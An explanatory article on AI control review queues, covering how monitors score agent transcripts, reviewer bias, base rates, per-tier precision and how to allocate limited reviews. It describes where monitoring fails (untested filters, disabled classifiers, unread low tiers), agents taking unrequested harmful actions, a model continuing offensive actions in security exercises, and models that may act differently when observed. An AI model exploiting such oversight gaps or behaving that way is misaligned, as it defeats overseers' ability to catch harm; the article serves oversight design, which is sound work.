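# How automated severity scores shape human reviewers in AI control setups

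## What a scored review queue is and what its reviewers do

A scored review queue is a list of cases that an automated system has scored for seriousness and sorted for people to check. Hospitals, banks and security teams have run such queues for years. Operators of AI systems now run them too, because an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, e.g. by writing and running code) can produce far more text in a day than any staff could read.

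The monitor, usually another language model, reads the agent's output and gives each case a severity score, which is a number or level for how serious the case looks. A tier is a band of scores that the operator handles the same way, such as High, Medium or Low. A flag is the monitor's mark that a case may need a person's attention. The reviewer is the person who reads the case and decides whether it is a violation, meaning an action that breaks the operator's rules.

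Scored review queues are used in AI control, the practice of running a model without assuming it is trustworthy and relying on monitoring and a limited number of human checks to catch the harm it might do. This approach depends heavily on the reviewers, who know before they read a case that a machine picked it and can often see the machine's score. Whether the score makes their verdicts better or worse is an open question, and the answer depends on how the operator sets up the queue.

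### One action, from agent to verdict

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a nightly backup that keeps failing. Halfway through, the agent widens the access permissions on a storage folder. The monitor reads the session's transcript, which records the user's instructions, the agent's messages and commands, and the results that came back. It scores the permission change 6 out of 10 and adds a sentence of explanation. The company labels scores of 8 and above High, 5 to 7 Medium, and the rest Low, so this case is Medium.

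Whether anyone reads this case depends on the review budget, the number of cases that people can read in a period. Suppose the reviewers read every High case, one in ten Medium cases and a handful of Low ones. This Medium case then has a nine in ten chance of going unread. If it does, it stays in the log with a score of 6 and no human verdict, which can easily be miscounted as a verdict of "harmless".

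If a reviewer does draw the case, she opens the transcript and looks for evidence that would settle it. She might find that the user asked for wider permissions twenty steps earlier, and close the case. If nobody asked for them and the repair did not need them, she can record a violation or escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more authority or time. That person might question the user or cut off the agent's access.

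Real queues have more stages. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described one of its own in its *Risk Report: February 2026*. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model then removed common kinds of false alarm, a summarising tool condensed what remained, and a researcher read the summaries along with about 20 full transcripts. That is about one full transcript for every 500 flags, so automated systems had already filtered or summarised nearly everything the researcher learned about the week's flags. Neither the monitor nor the employees found any action in real use that would have contributed much to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was looking for.

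The company tested the monitor, which caught 91% of 187 synthetic cases and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include harmful actions. Nobody had tested the filter behind it in the same way. That gap matters because reviewers can't catch violations that the filter discards, and the losses at each stage multiply. If a monitor places 90% of violations in the tiers that reviewers sample, they read half the cases in those tiers, and they recognise 80% of the violations they see, the queue catches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of all violations.

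Escalation is even harder to measure. Anthropic assigns ample staff to major problems and is less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. It had not evaluated how well these follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It expected them to catch blatant misbehaviour but was less sure about subtle cases that leave no obvious proof.

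Review can also fail because flags never reach the queue. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off both logging and blocking, so no flag from that traffic reached a reviewer. These users were people, not agents, but the same failure in an agent queue would look like a week without incidents, and nothing in the log would show otherwise.

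### Catch rates, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

Two rates describe a reviewer's verdicts. The catch rate, H, is the share of real violations she identifies. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless cases she calls violations. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who calls everything a violation has a catch rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists worked out in the middle of the twentieth century for problems such as reading radar screens, uses the two rates together to separate skill from willingness. It assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is. Across harmless cases these impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Across violations they follow the same curve, shifted upwards by a distance d′ (read "d-prime"). The reviewer says "violation" whenever the impression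 passes a threshold. If zero lies midway between the centres of the two curves and the threshold sits at c, then

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The function z reverses Φ and turns a rate back into a standard normal score. Applying z to both equations and then subtracting one from the other gives the first formula below; adding them gives the second.

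d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, is how well a reviewer tells violations from harmless cases, regardless of how readily she says "violation". A d′ of zero means she is guessing. The criterion, c, is how much evidence she wants before she says "violation", so a higher c means she is more reluctant to say it. Three invented reviewers show why both measures are useful.

| Reviewer | Catch rate (H) | False alarm rate (F) | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
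|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 52% | 2% | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| C | 52% | 10% | 1.33 | 0.62 |

B and C miss the same share of violations for different reasons. B can tell the cases apart as well as A can but requires more evidence before calling something a violation, so discussing how much evidence is enough might fix the problem. C has trouble telling the cases apart and probably needs training or more time per case. A manager who knew only the 52% figure couldn't tell which remedy each reviewer needs.

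Showing a reviewer the monitor's score can change her d′ or her criterion. It can raise her d′ if the monitor detected something she would have overlooked. Even if the score adds no new information, it may lower her criterion on High cases and raise it on Low ones. She then catches more in the High cases, which looks like an improvement if only those cases are examined, but she also raises more false alarms there and misses more in the Low tier, where fewer people look.

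The formulas need enough cases with known answers. Five catches out of five makes H equal to 1, and z(1) is infinite. Analysts commonly add half a case to the catches and a whole case to the total, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, but five cases are still too few to be informative. d′ and c also don't measure precision, the share of flagged cases that are real violations. Precision depends on the base rate (the share of all cases that are violations), so when violations are rare, even a good monitor can produce a queue of mostly harmless cases.

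### Automation bias, anchoring and the low-prevalence effect

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated judgement, or on the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from research in the 1990s on pilots and their cockpit aids. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) applies the phrase to national security decisions. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People commit errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software with a scanning tool, uses these standard definitions. A graded score blurs this distinction somewhat, because a 2 out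 of 10 is both advice to close the case and the absence of an alarm.

People can also stop relying on an aid that could help them, often because it has given too many false alarms. Human factors researchers call this disuse. A reviewer who has closed forty harmless High cases in a row may well dismiss the next High score.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards a number they have just seen. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. They had no reason to think the wheel's number was related to the answer, so anchoring, unlike automation bias, doesn't require trust in the source. A severity score usually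 carries some information, so a reviewer should move her judgement slightly towards it. It is hard to tell whether she moves too far, so researchers test this by showing people scores that the researchers know are wrong.

The low-prevalence effect, a finding from visual-search research, is the rise in missed targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people looking for tools in cluttered displays, which stood in for airport baggage images, missed a much larger share when a tool appeared in 1% of displays than when it appeared in half. Much of the later work attributes this to a change in the criterion. After a long run of harmless cases, people want more evidence before they say "target", so c rises, while d′ changes less.

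People who check AI agents may also pay less attention when malicious actions are rare. Claude Code usually asks its user before it runs a command outside a list of allowed ones. Anthropic judged this check to be weak, probably because so few of the commands are malicious that users pay little attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a later test in which testers stopped 143 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. Neither observation shows that rarity is the cause, since boredom or haste could produce the same behaviour.

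### What is known about automation bias with AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest recent survey of the evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias in it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Both kinds of error appear in studies of non-AI aids in aviation and task monitoring. For AI, they find evidence of the bias in highly automated tasks and in assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They add that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

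In a randomised study of a task fairly close to a reviewer's job, 2,784 people annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. The effort result is the worrying one for a review queue, because agreeing with a monitor takes a click, whereas disagreeing may take half an hour of reading and a written reason. Annotating is simpler than judging an agent's conduct, so the study is better evidence that effort matters than of how much it would matter in a review queue.

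Bengio and colleagues are cautious about remedies for over-reliance. They mention helping people form accurate expectations of a system, partly because early experience with it shapes later behaviour. They also mention making people think slowly and deliberately, which can counter anchoring on the first suggestion. Organisations could test employees periodically or run "reliance drills" to check for over-reliance. Most of the support for making people more accountable, or for varying their tasks, comes from work outside AI.

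They also acknowledge the limits of keeping a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for human oversight of automated decisions. The decisions often come too fast for anyone to intervene, and people who do intervene tend to trust the system more than they should. Reviewing a sample afterwards avoids the problem of speed, but it catches some harm only after the fact and doesn't address misplaced trust.

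### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

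That last duty is weaker than it may sound. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, it falls on the provider, who must deliver a system that enables overseers to remain aware of the bias. Article 14(4) sets no catch rate for overseers to reach. A warning on the screen might be enough, even though someone who knows about anchoring can still be anchored. Article 14 goes further only for certain remote biometric identification systems, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

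None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for many systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives that date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This includes Article 14, which is in Section 2.

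It is less clear how the article would apply to a scored review queue. The article covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and a company's internal coding agent may well fall outside them. Its wording on automation bias also concerns the output of the high-risk system itself. In a review queue, the output that people may trust too much comes from a second system, the monitor. The wording clearly fits that case only if the monitor counts as part of the high-risk system.

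### Evidence from screening, alerts and risk scores

Few experiments have studied people reviewing the transcripts of AI agents, so most of what is known about scored queues comes from other fields. Radiologists read mammograms on which software has marked suspicious areas, security analysts go through automated alerts, drug-safety staff review reports that an algorithm has selected, and caseworkers in public services see a risk score beside a family's file. These jobs resemble AI review in the ways that matter most: software produces an assessment before or alongside the person's, real cases are usually rare, and there is never enough time to look at everything. Researchers have also had years to measure how reviewers perform in these fields, and in some of them the correct answer eventually becomes known. For example, a biopsy or a later scan can show that a radiologist was wrong.

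A transcript differs from a mammogram in ways that could change the size of the effects. It is long, and a reviewer may have to connect an instruction near the beginning with a command near the end to see a violation, because neither is suspicious alone. Checking the monitor's score can therefore take almost as long as judging the case without it. Explaining the score may then fail to reduce over-reliance. In the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone, but could increase it in other conditions.

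The verdict can also depend on what the agent believed about its situation. When Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises, one question was whether a model had believed it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment of the incidents, staff edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models never pursued anything beyond the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop the task. No definitive test can settle a question like that, so two careful reviewers could disagree about it, and a catch rate can be calculated only if somebody knows the right answer.

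The reviewed system may also be capable of deception. Unlike a tumour in a screening programme, an AI system might change its behaviour when it is being observed, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real deployment. Catch rates on staged cases may therefore be a poor guide to catch rates on real ones. Security work is the nearest comparison, because intruders also hide, but unlike most intruders, an AI agent writes most of the record that the reviewer reads.

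## Working out how many flags in each tier are real

The permission change in the backup example scored 6 out of 10. A 6 might mean that the agent almost certainly did something minor, or that there is a modest chance it did something terrible. Suppose a monitor is 90% sure that one agent overwrote a colleague's notes, which rates 2 for harm, and 20% sure that another agent copied customer records to an outside server, which rates 9. Probability times harm is 1.8 in both cases. A monitor that reports only this product puts both cases in the same tier, even though a reviewer should restore the notes in the first case and quickly find out whether the records were copied in the second.

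### Scoring harm separately

Anthropic graded harm on its own scale in the research behind its August 2026 decision to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. A model re-graded sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged in May and June. On the harm scale, 0 is a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

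A second scale, also from 0 to 10, recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. An agent that deletes production rows on request and one that deletes them on its own initiative both get a 7 for harm and differ only on the second scale. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that scored at least 7 for harm and that the user had not explicitly asked for. Both figures describe only flagged sessions from accounts that had opted in to data use, so neither is a base rate for Claude Code as a whole.

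Neither scale is a probability. This matters less for an agent than for a smoke alarm, because the log usually shows that a command ran. Reviewers are more often unsure what the command did and whether anyone had authorised it. Security analysts call alerts that correctly describe something the organisation allows "benign triggers". Likewise, a harm score can be right about a case that isn't a violation, so a tier full of 7s may contain very few violations.

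### Precision in each tier

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 transcripts a week, of which 50 contain serious violations. The base rate is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The monitor sorts the transcripts like this:

| Tier | Violations | Harmless cases | Share of all violations | Share of all harmless cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 200 | 60% | 0.2% | 13% |
| Medium | 12 | 1,999 | 24% | 2% | 0.6% |
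| Low | 8 | 97,751 | 16% | 97.8% | 0.008% |

A case this monitor rates High is more than six times as likely to be harmless as to be a violation. The monitor is still good by most standards, since it rates 60% of violations High but only one in 500 harmless cases.

In practice nobody has the first two columns, since filling them in would require reading everything. An operator is more likely to have estimates of the base rate and of how the monitor sorts violations and harmless cases. Bayes' rule turns these into a precision. Write V for "the case is a violation" and T for "the case is in this tier". The share of cases that are both is P(V) × P(T | V), where P(T | V) is the share of violations that land in the tier. It is also P(T) × P(V | T), where P(V | T) is the precision. Setting the two equal and dividing by P(T) gives

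P(V | T) = P(V) × P(T | V) ÷ [P(V) × P(T | V) + P(not V) × P(T | not V)].

For High, that is 0.0005 × 0.6 ÷ (0.0005 × 0.6 + 0.9995 × 0.002), or about 0.13.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that a transcript contains a violation are 50 to 99,950, or 1 to 1,999. A violation is 300 times as likely as a harmless transcript to score High (60% against 0.2%), so a High score multiplies the odds by 300, to 300 to 1,999, a probability of 13%. A Medium score multiplies them by 12, and a Low score by about 0.16. These multipliers are called likelihood ratios and depend on the monitor, whereas the starting odds come from the traffic it reads.

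Now suppose violations become ten times rarer, perhaps because the company has switched to a better-behaved model, and the monitor stays the same. There are then 5 violations a week, and the expected numbers are:

| Tier | Violations | Harmless cases | Precision | Precision before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Medium | 1.2 | 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Low | 0.8 | 97,795 | 0.0008% | 0.008% |

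Reviewers used to find a violation in about one in eight High cases, and now they find one in 68. But the High tier has shrunk only from 230 cases to 203, a drop that could be mistaken for ordinary week-to-week variation. A manager who tracks the number of flags would notice almost no change, even though the monitor would seem to reviewers to have stopped working.

As a rule of thumb, an operator can compare the expected number of false flags with the expected number of true ones. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states that, in systems that search a population for a few targets, precision starts to degrade once the two numbers are comparable and collapses when false flags far outnumber true ones. In the first table, false flags already outnumber true ones in the High tier.

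The result also depends on whether a case is a single action or a whole transcript. Suppose a monitor scores each action in transcripts of 200 actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. About 18% of entirely harmless transcripts will then contain at least one flag (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A false alarm rate that is low per action can therefore be unmanageable per transcript, and the per-transcript rate rises as agents work for longer.

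### Why false alarms matter more than catches when violations are rare

The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging what a piece of evidence shows. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does.

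Axelsson applied the same reasoning to intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million. If the detector flags all 20 of those records and only one in 100,000 harmless ones, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags 70% of the 20 instead, the figure falls to 58%. If it flags all 20 but also flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only 2% of its alarms are real.

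The two rates have such different effects because the catch rate can't go above 100%. When violations are rare, the odds that a flag is real are roughly the base rate times H ÷ F, where H and F are now the monitor's own catch rate and false alarm rate. A monitor that already catches 60% of violations can improve those odds by at most two-thirds by catching more, but its false alarm rate can fall by a factor of 10 or even 100. In the High tier above, a perfect catch rate would raise precision from 13% to 20%, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to 60%.

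This argument is about precision, but operators also want to catch violations. A perfect catch rate would also show reviewers 20 more violations a week, which might matter far more than higher precision. The false alarm rate largely determines whether reviewers have time to read a tier and whether they take it seriously, while the catch rate determines how much harm the tier misses.

Raising the score that counts as High reduces false alarms, but this has limits. In the mathematical model in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, false flags fall very quickly as the threshold rises, but beyond some point the system also loses true targets, and precision may level off. Monitors for AI agents may reach these limits sooner. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of dataset and monitor and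 found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were on safe runs. When they sorted the 510 alarms by the monitors' own scores, true and false alarms were mixed throughout, and no cut-off cleanly separated them.

Roughly half of those alarms were real, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% because it comes from benchmark datasets, and precision on a test set doesn't carry over to real traffic. Suppose one run in five in a test set is unsafe and half of the alarms are real. An alarm then raises the odds that a run is unsafe from 1 to 4 to even, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. If only one run in 2,000 were unsafe, the same alarm would be right about 0.2% of the time. An operator using a benchmark result should therefore recalculate precision for their own traffic from the benchmark's catch rate and false alarm rate, though even those two rates may change when the cases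 look different.

Axelsson also looked at cases where a detector raises no alarm. These are almost always harmless, however poor the detector, because nearly all cases are harmless to begin with. In the example above, 99.99% of cases in the Low tier are harmless. But a broken monitor that scored every transcript Low would still be right 99.95% of the time while missing all 50 violations, so readers can learn little about the monitor from the 99.99% figure.

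Axelsson saw no reason for the problem to ease, since faster computers would produce more logs without a matching rise in attacks. He has been right so far. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That is about the precision of the Low tier in the example, even though every item in this stream was already an alert. The paper describes analysts coping by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the tool's severity scores.

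### How people respond to alarms that are often false

Disuse caused by false alarms is also called the "cry wolf" effect. Axelsson assumed that most operators would lose faith in a system once half of its alarms were false. He based this on studies of power stations and similar plants because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends a lot on whether people can check an alarm and how busy they are.

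When people can't check whether alarms are true, many respond to about as many as they expect to be true, which is called probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

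Matching produces more errors than ignoring the alarms. If 30% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them, someone who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 70% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 30% of them is right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). But the person who ignores every alarm also misses every real event, so ignoring them all is a good strategy only where a miss is about as bad as a false alarm.

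*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports the most useful experiments for a review queue. In a simulated chemical plant, 256 participants across four experiments did arithmetic or other tasks while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only how common faulty containers were, so the alarms' precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants practised with feedback and then saw the system's true figures. A right decision earned two points, and a wrong one of either kind lost two.

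In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. By the second half, those whose alarms had 10% precision responded to about 16% of them on average, while those whose alarms had 70% or 90% precision responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to almost all. All-or-nothing behaviour was much more common than Bliss and colleagues had found, perhaps because the new experiment included very high and very low precision.

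In the second experiment, participants could look up the true state of the container, which took about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, people checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms when precision was 10%, but on only 82% when it was 70%, because at the higher precision they more often believed the alarm without checking. Because checking took time, participants with low-precision alarms completed about 61 arithmetic tasks on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

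Making each check take about 14 seconds had little effect on how people responded to alarms, but adding another task had more. In the fourth experiment, three of the 12 people whose alarms had 10% precision ignored more than 90% of them, and those whose alarms had 70% precision now believed most of them without checking. So a reviewer may keep reading low-precision flags carefully while her workload is manageable, but start to dismiss them when she has other work to do.

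These results are only partly encouraging for review queues. Participants could get a perfect answer in eight seconds, whereas a reviewer may read for half an hour and still be unsure. They were also students working for less than about an hour, and the lowest share of real alarms they faced was one in ten. Where people can't check alarms and a miss would be serious, Manzey and colleagues recommend that the organisation tell them exactly how to respond rather than leave it to their judgement. They also mention graded alarms that show how likely an event is.

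Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, studied a task closer to reviewing a queue. They asked volunteers, mostly from computing courses, to act as junior security analysts and judge 50 alarms about impossible travel, in which someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between logins. One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones. The other saw 7 true and 43 false, a precision of 14%. Nobody learned how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right. The analysis covered 51 people.

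The median catch rate was 83% in the first group and 86% in the second. The difference was not significant, but the measurement is rough because the second group had only seven true alarms. The second group took about 40% longer. Its members' median precision, the share of the alarms they escalated that were true, was 33%, compared with 80% in the first group.

Bayes' rule predicts most of that last result even if reviewers' judgement stays the same. The averages for the first group imply that its members caught about 78% of true alarms and wrongly escalated about 28% of false ones. Someone with those rates would have a precision of 74% on the first queue and 31% on the second. Overall accuracy was also nearly the same, at 75% and 76%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that low-precision queues slow people down than that they make people worse at telling true alarms from false ones.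 It didn't test the much lower base rates at which the low-prevalence effect is strongest.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to do what an alert calls for, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing as long as no alert appears. In a review queue, a reviewer complies when she treats a High case as a violation, and she relies on the monitor when she leaves Low cases alone.

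Compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, while reliance should depend on how often the absence of an alarm is correct. Participants in experiments by Manzey and colleagues mostly behaved that way. When they had a way to check and a light workload, they almost never checked a "no fault" signal that was right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of such signals when they were right 93% of the time. With the extra task, they checked only about 9% of the signals that were right 93% of the time. False alarms had no clear effect on reliance, although Manzey and colleagues note that some other experiments have found one. If those experiments are right, many false High flags could also make reviewers trust the Low tier less, which might be useful.

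The participants could adjust because a buzzer had told them about every mistake during practice. Reviewers working through a queue get no such feedback. A violation in the Low tier usually goes unnoticed, so they have little reason to trust Low scores less. Low scores are also right so often that even a careful reviewer could open thousands of Low-tier cases without finding a violation.

### Estimating the base rate

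The easiest way to estimate the base rate is from the number of flags. If f is the share of all transcripts that land in High, the base rate is (f − F) ÷ (H − F), where H is the share of violations that the monitor puts in High and F is the share of harmless cases it puts there. Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, f is 0.23%, F is 0.20% and H is 60%, which gives the correct base rate of 0.05%.

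The estimate is unreliable when violations are rare because it depends on the gap between 0.23% and 0.20%. If an operator measures F on 10,000 transcripts known to be harmless, the standard error is about 0.045 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. The estimate could easily come out at zero or at more than double the true figure.

Reading cases is more reliable. Reviewers can read all 230 cases in High and count the violations. Medium needs a random sample, and a sample of 200 cases has more than a one in four chance of containing none of the tier's 12 violations. If the sample contains one, the estimate for the whole tier is about 10, and if it contains two, about 20. Reviewers have to pool several weeks of samples to get a stable estimate. The Low tier, with one violation in about 12,000 cases, needs other methods.

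Reviewers make mistakes too, so Bayes' rule applies to them as well as to the monitor. If a reviewer who catches 80% of violations and mistakes 2% of harmless cases for violations read all of Medium, she would report about 10 real violations and 40 false ones. An operator who accepted all her verdicts would conclude that the tier contained 50 violations instead of 12. A second, independent reading of just those 50 cases would remove much of this error.

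The count should exclude cases that the operator planted. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The rate of moderate alerts was therefore below one in 10,000, but the base rate of real violations can't be calculated from this without the monitor's catch rate and precision. The zero at the highest level also doesn't rule out violations that the monitor would have failed to recognise. OpenAI did find that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is a useful check on the catch rate, but it probably overstates it, since employees tend to report what is easy to notice.

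Another option is to learn from runs already known to be safe. Yan and colleagues trained a system on verified safe runs that had not set off the monitor, together with unlabelled alarms, and used it to rank alarms by how likely they were to be false. When only 5% of alarms could be reviewed, it found a third more false alarms than the best competing method. However, the monitor had correctly passed all the known safe runs, so they may differ from the safe runs it wrongly flagged. The method ranks alarms usefully, but Yan and colleagues don't claim that it can estimate what share of them are false, so someone still has to read a sample to estimate that.

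### When the numbers drift

Any of these estimates can go out of date, because a new model may break the rules more or less often than the last one, or in ways nobody has tested the monitor on.

The way people use the model also changes. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In August, the company began making auto mode, which lets Claude work longer without interruption, the default. Sessions from September may therefore contain more actions than sessions from May, and so more chances for a false alarm, even if the model and the monitor are identical.

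Changes to the monitor are easier to measure but can be just as disruptive. An update can raise the number of flags even when the agents behave as before. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the auto mode classifier with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic improved it. On the attacks Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the test attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

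An operator can tell whether the monitor or the traffic has changed by running every new version of the monitor on a fixed set of transcripts with known answers. If the scores on that set move, the monitor has changed. If they hold steady while the High tier grows, the traffic has probably changed, and reviewers need to read a fresh sample from each tier to find out whether the extra cases are violations. The set needs new transcripts from time to time, because a monitor can still score last year's agents accurately while making mistakes on this year's.

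## Dividing a limited number of reviews and escalations

Once an operator has a rough precision for each tier, they need to decide which cases people will read. The monitor in the example scores 100,000 transcripts a week. If the staff have time to read 500, the other 99,500 go unread however the operator divides the work. AI control researchers generally assume that people audit a small fixed share of all outputs (here 0.5%) and judge a setup by what it achieves within that share.

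### The allocation rule

The next review should go to the case with the highest value of

chance of a violation × harm × reviewer's catch rate ÷ minutes needed.

The first three terms give the harm that a review will uncover on average, and dividing by the minutes gives the harm uncovered per minute of reading. Suppose a reviewer is about to spend 30 minutes on a case that yields 2 units of harm per minute, while an unread case would yield 5. Spending those 30 minutes on the second case instead uncovers 90 more units. An operator who makes every such swap ends up with the order that the rule gives. Very long cases complicate this slightly, because a half-finished review is rarely half as useful as a complete one.

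The harm term needs a scale on which twice the number means twice the damage, but most severity scales only rank cases. The overwritten notes (90% likely, harm 2) and the copied customer records (20% likely, harm 9) tied at 1.8 earlier. If the company would pay a thousand times as much to avoid the leak as to avoid losing the notes, the leak's expected harm is over 200 times as great. The harm term should also count only harm that a review can still prevent or limit, which is a reason to review some cases sooner than others.

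The catch rate depends on who reads the case. A reviewer who doesn't know the programming language in a transcript might catch only 10% of the violations in it, so the rule would assign her a different case and give that transcript to a colleague.

Operators may have no good figure for how many minutes a review takes. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security work, notes that there is no standard method for measuring the effort an alert takes. Industry figures mostly record elapsed time, which includes the hours an alert spends waiting. The model therefore relies on practitioners' experience and assumes ten minutes for a low-severity alert, with two for a first look, five for analysis and three for writing it up. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) assume that every alert takes equally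 long, because they know of no accepted way to predict the time. An operator who logs the active reading time for each case would soon have better numbers than either paper.

### Spending 500 reviews

Suppose for now that harm, catch rate and minutes are the same in every tier. Under the rule, reviewers then read the tiers from highest precision to lowest. They read all 230 High cases, which contain 30 violations, and use the remaining 270 reviews on a random sample of Medium cases, which contains 1.6 violations on average. About 31.6 of the week's 50 violations therefore reach a reviewer.

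The yield per review falls about 22-fold from High to Medium and another 73-fold from Medium to Low. These gaps are so large that the order of priority stays the same even if guesses about the other terms are quite wrong. If a High case takes 45 minutes and a Medium case takes 15, reviewing High cases still yields about seven times as much per minute. A violation in Low would have to be about 1,600 times as harmful as one in High for the two tiers to deserve equal priority.

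The gaps also limit how much extra reviewers can help. Doubling the number of reviews to 1,000 would catch only three more violations a week, and halving it to 250 would catch only 1.5 fewer. Once reviewers have read the whole High tier, improving the monitor is likely to help more than hiring.

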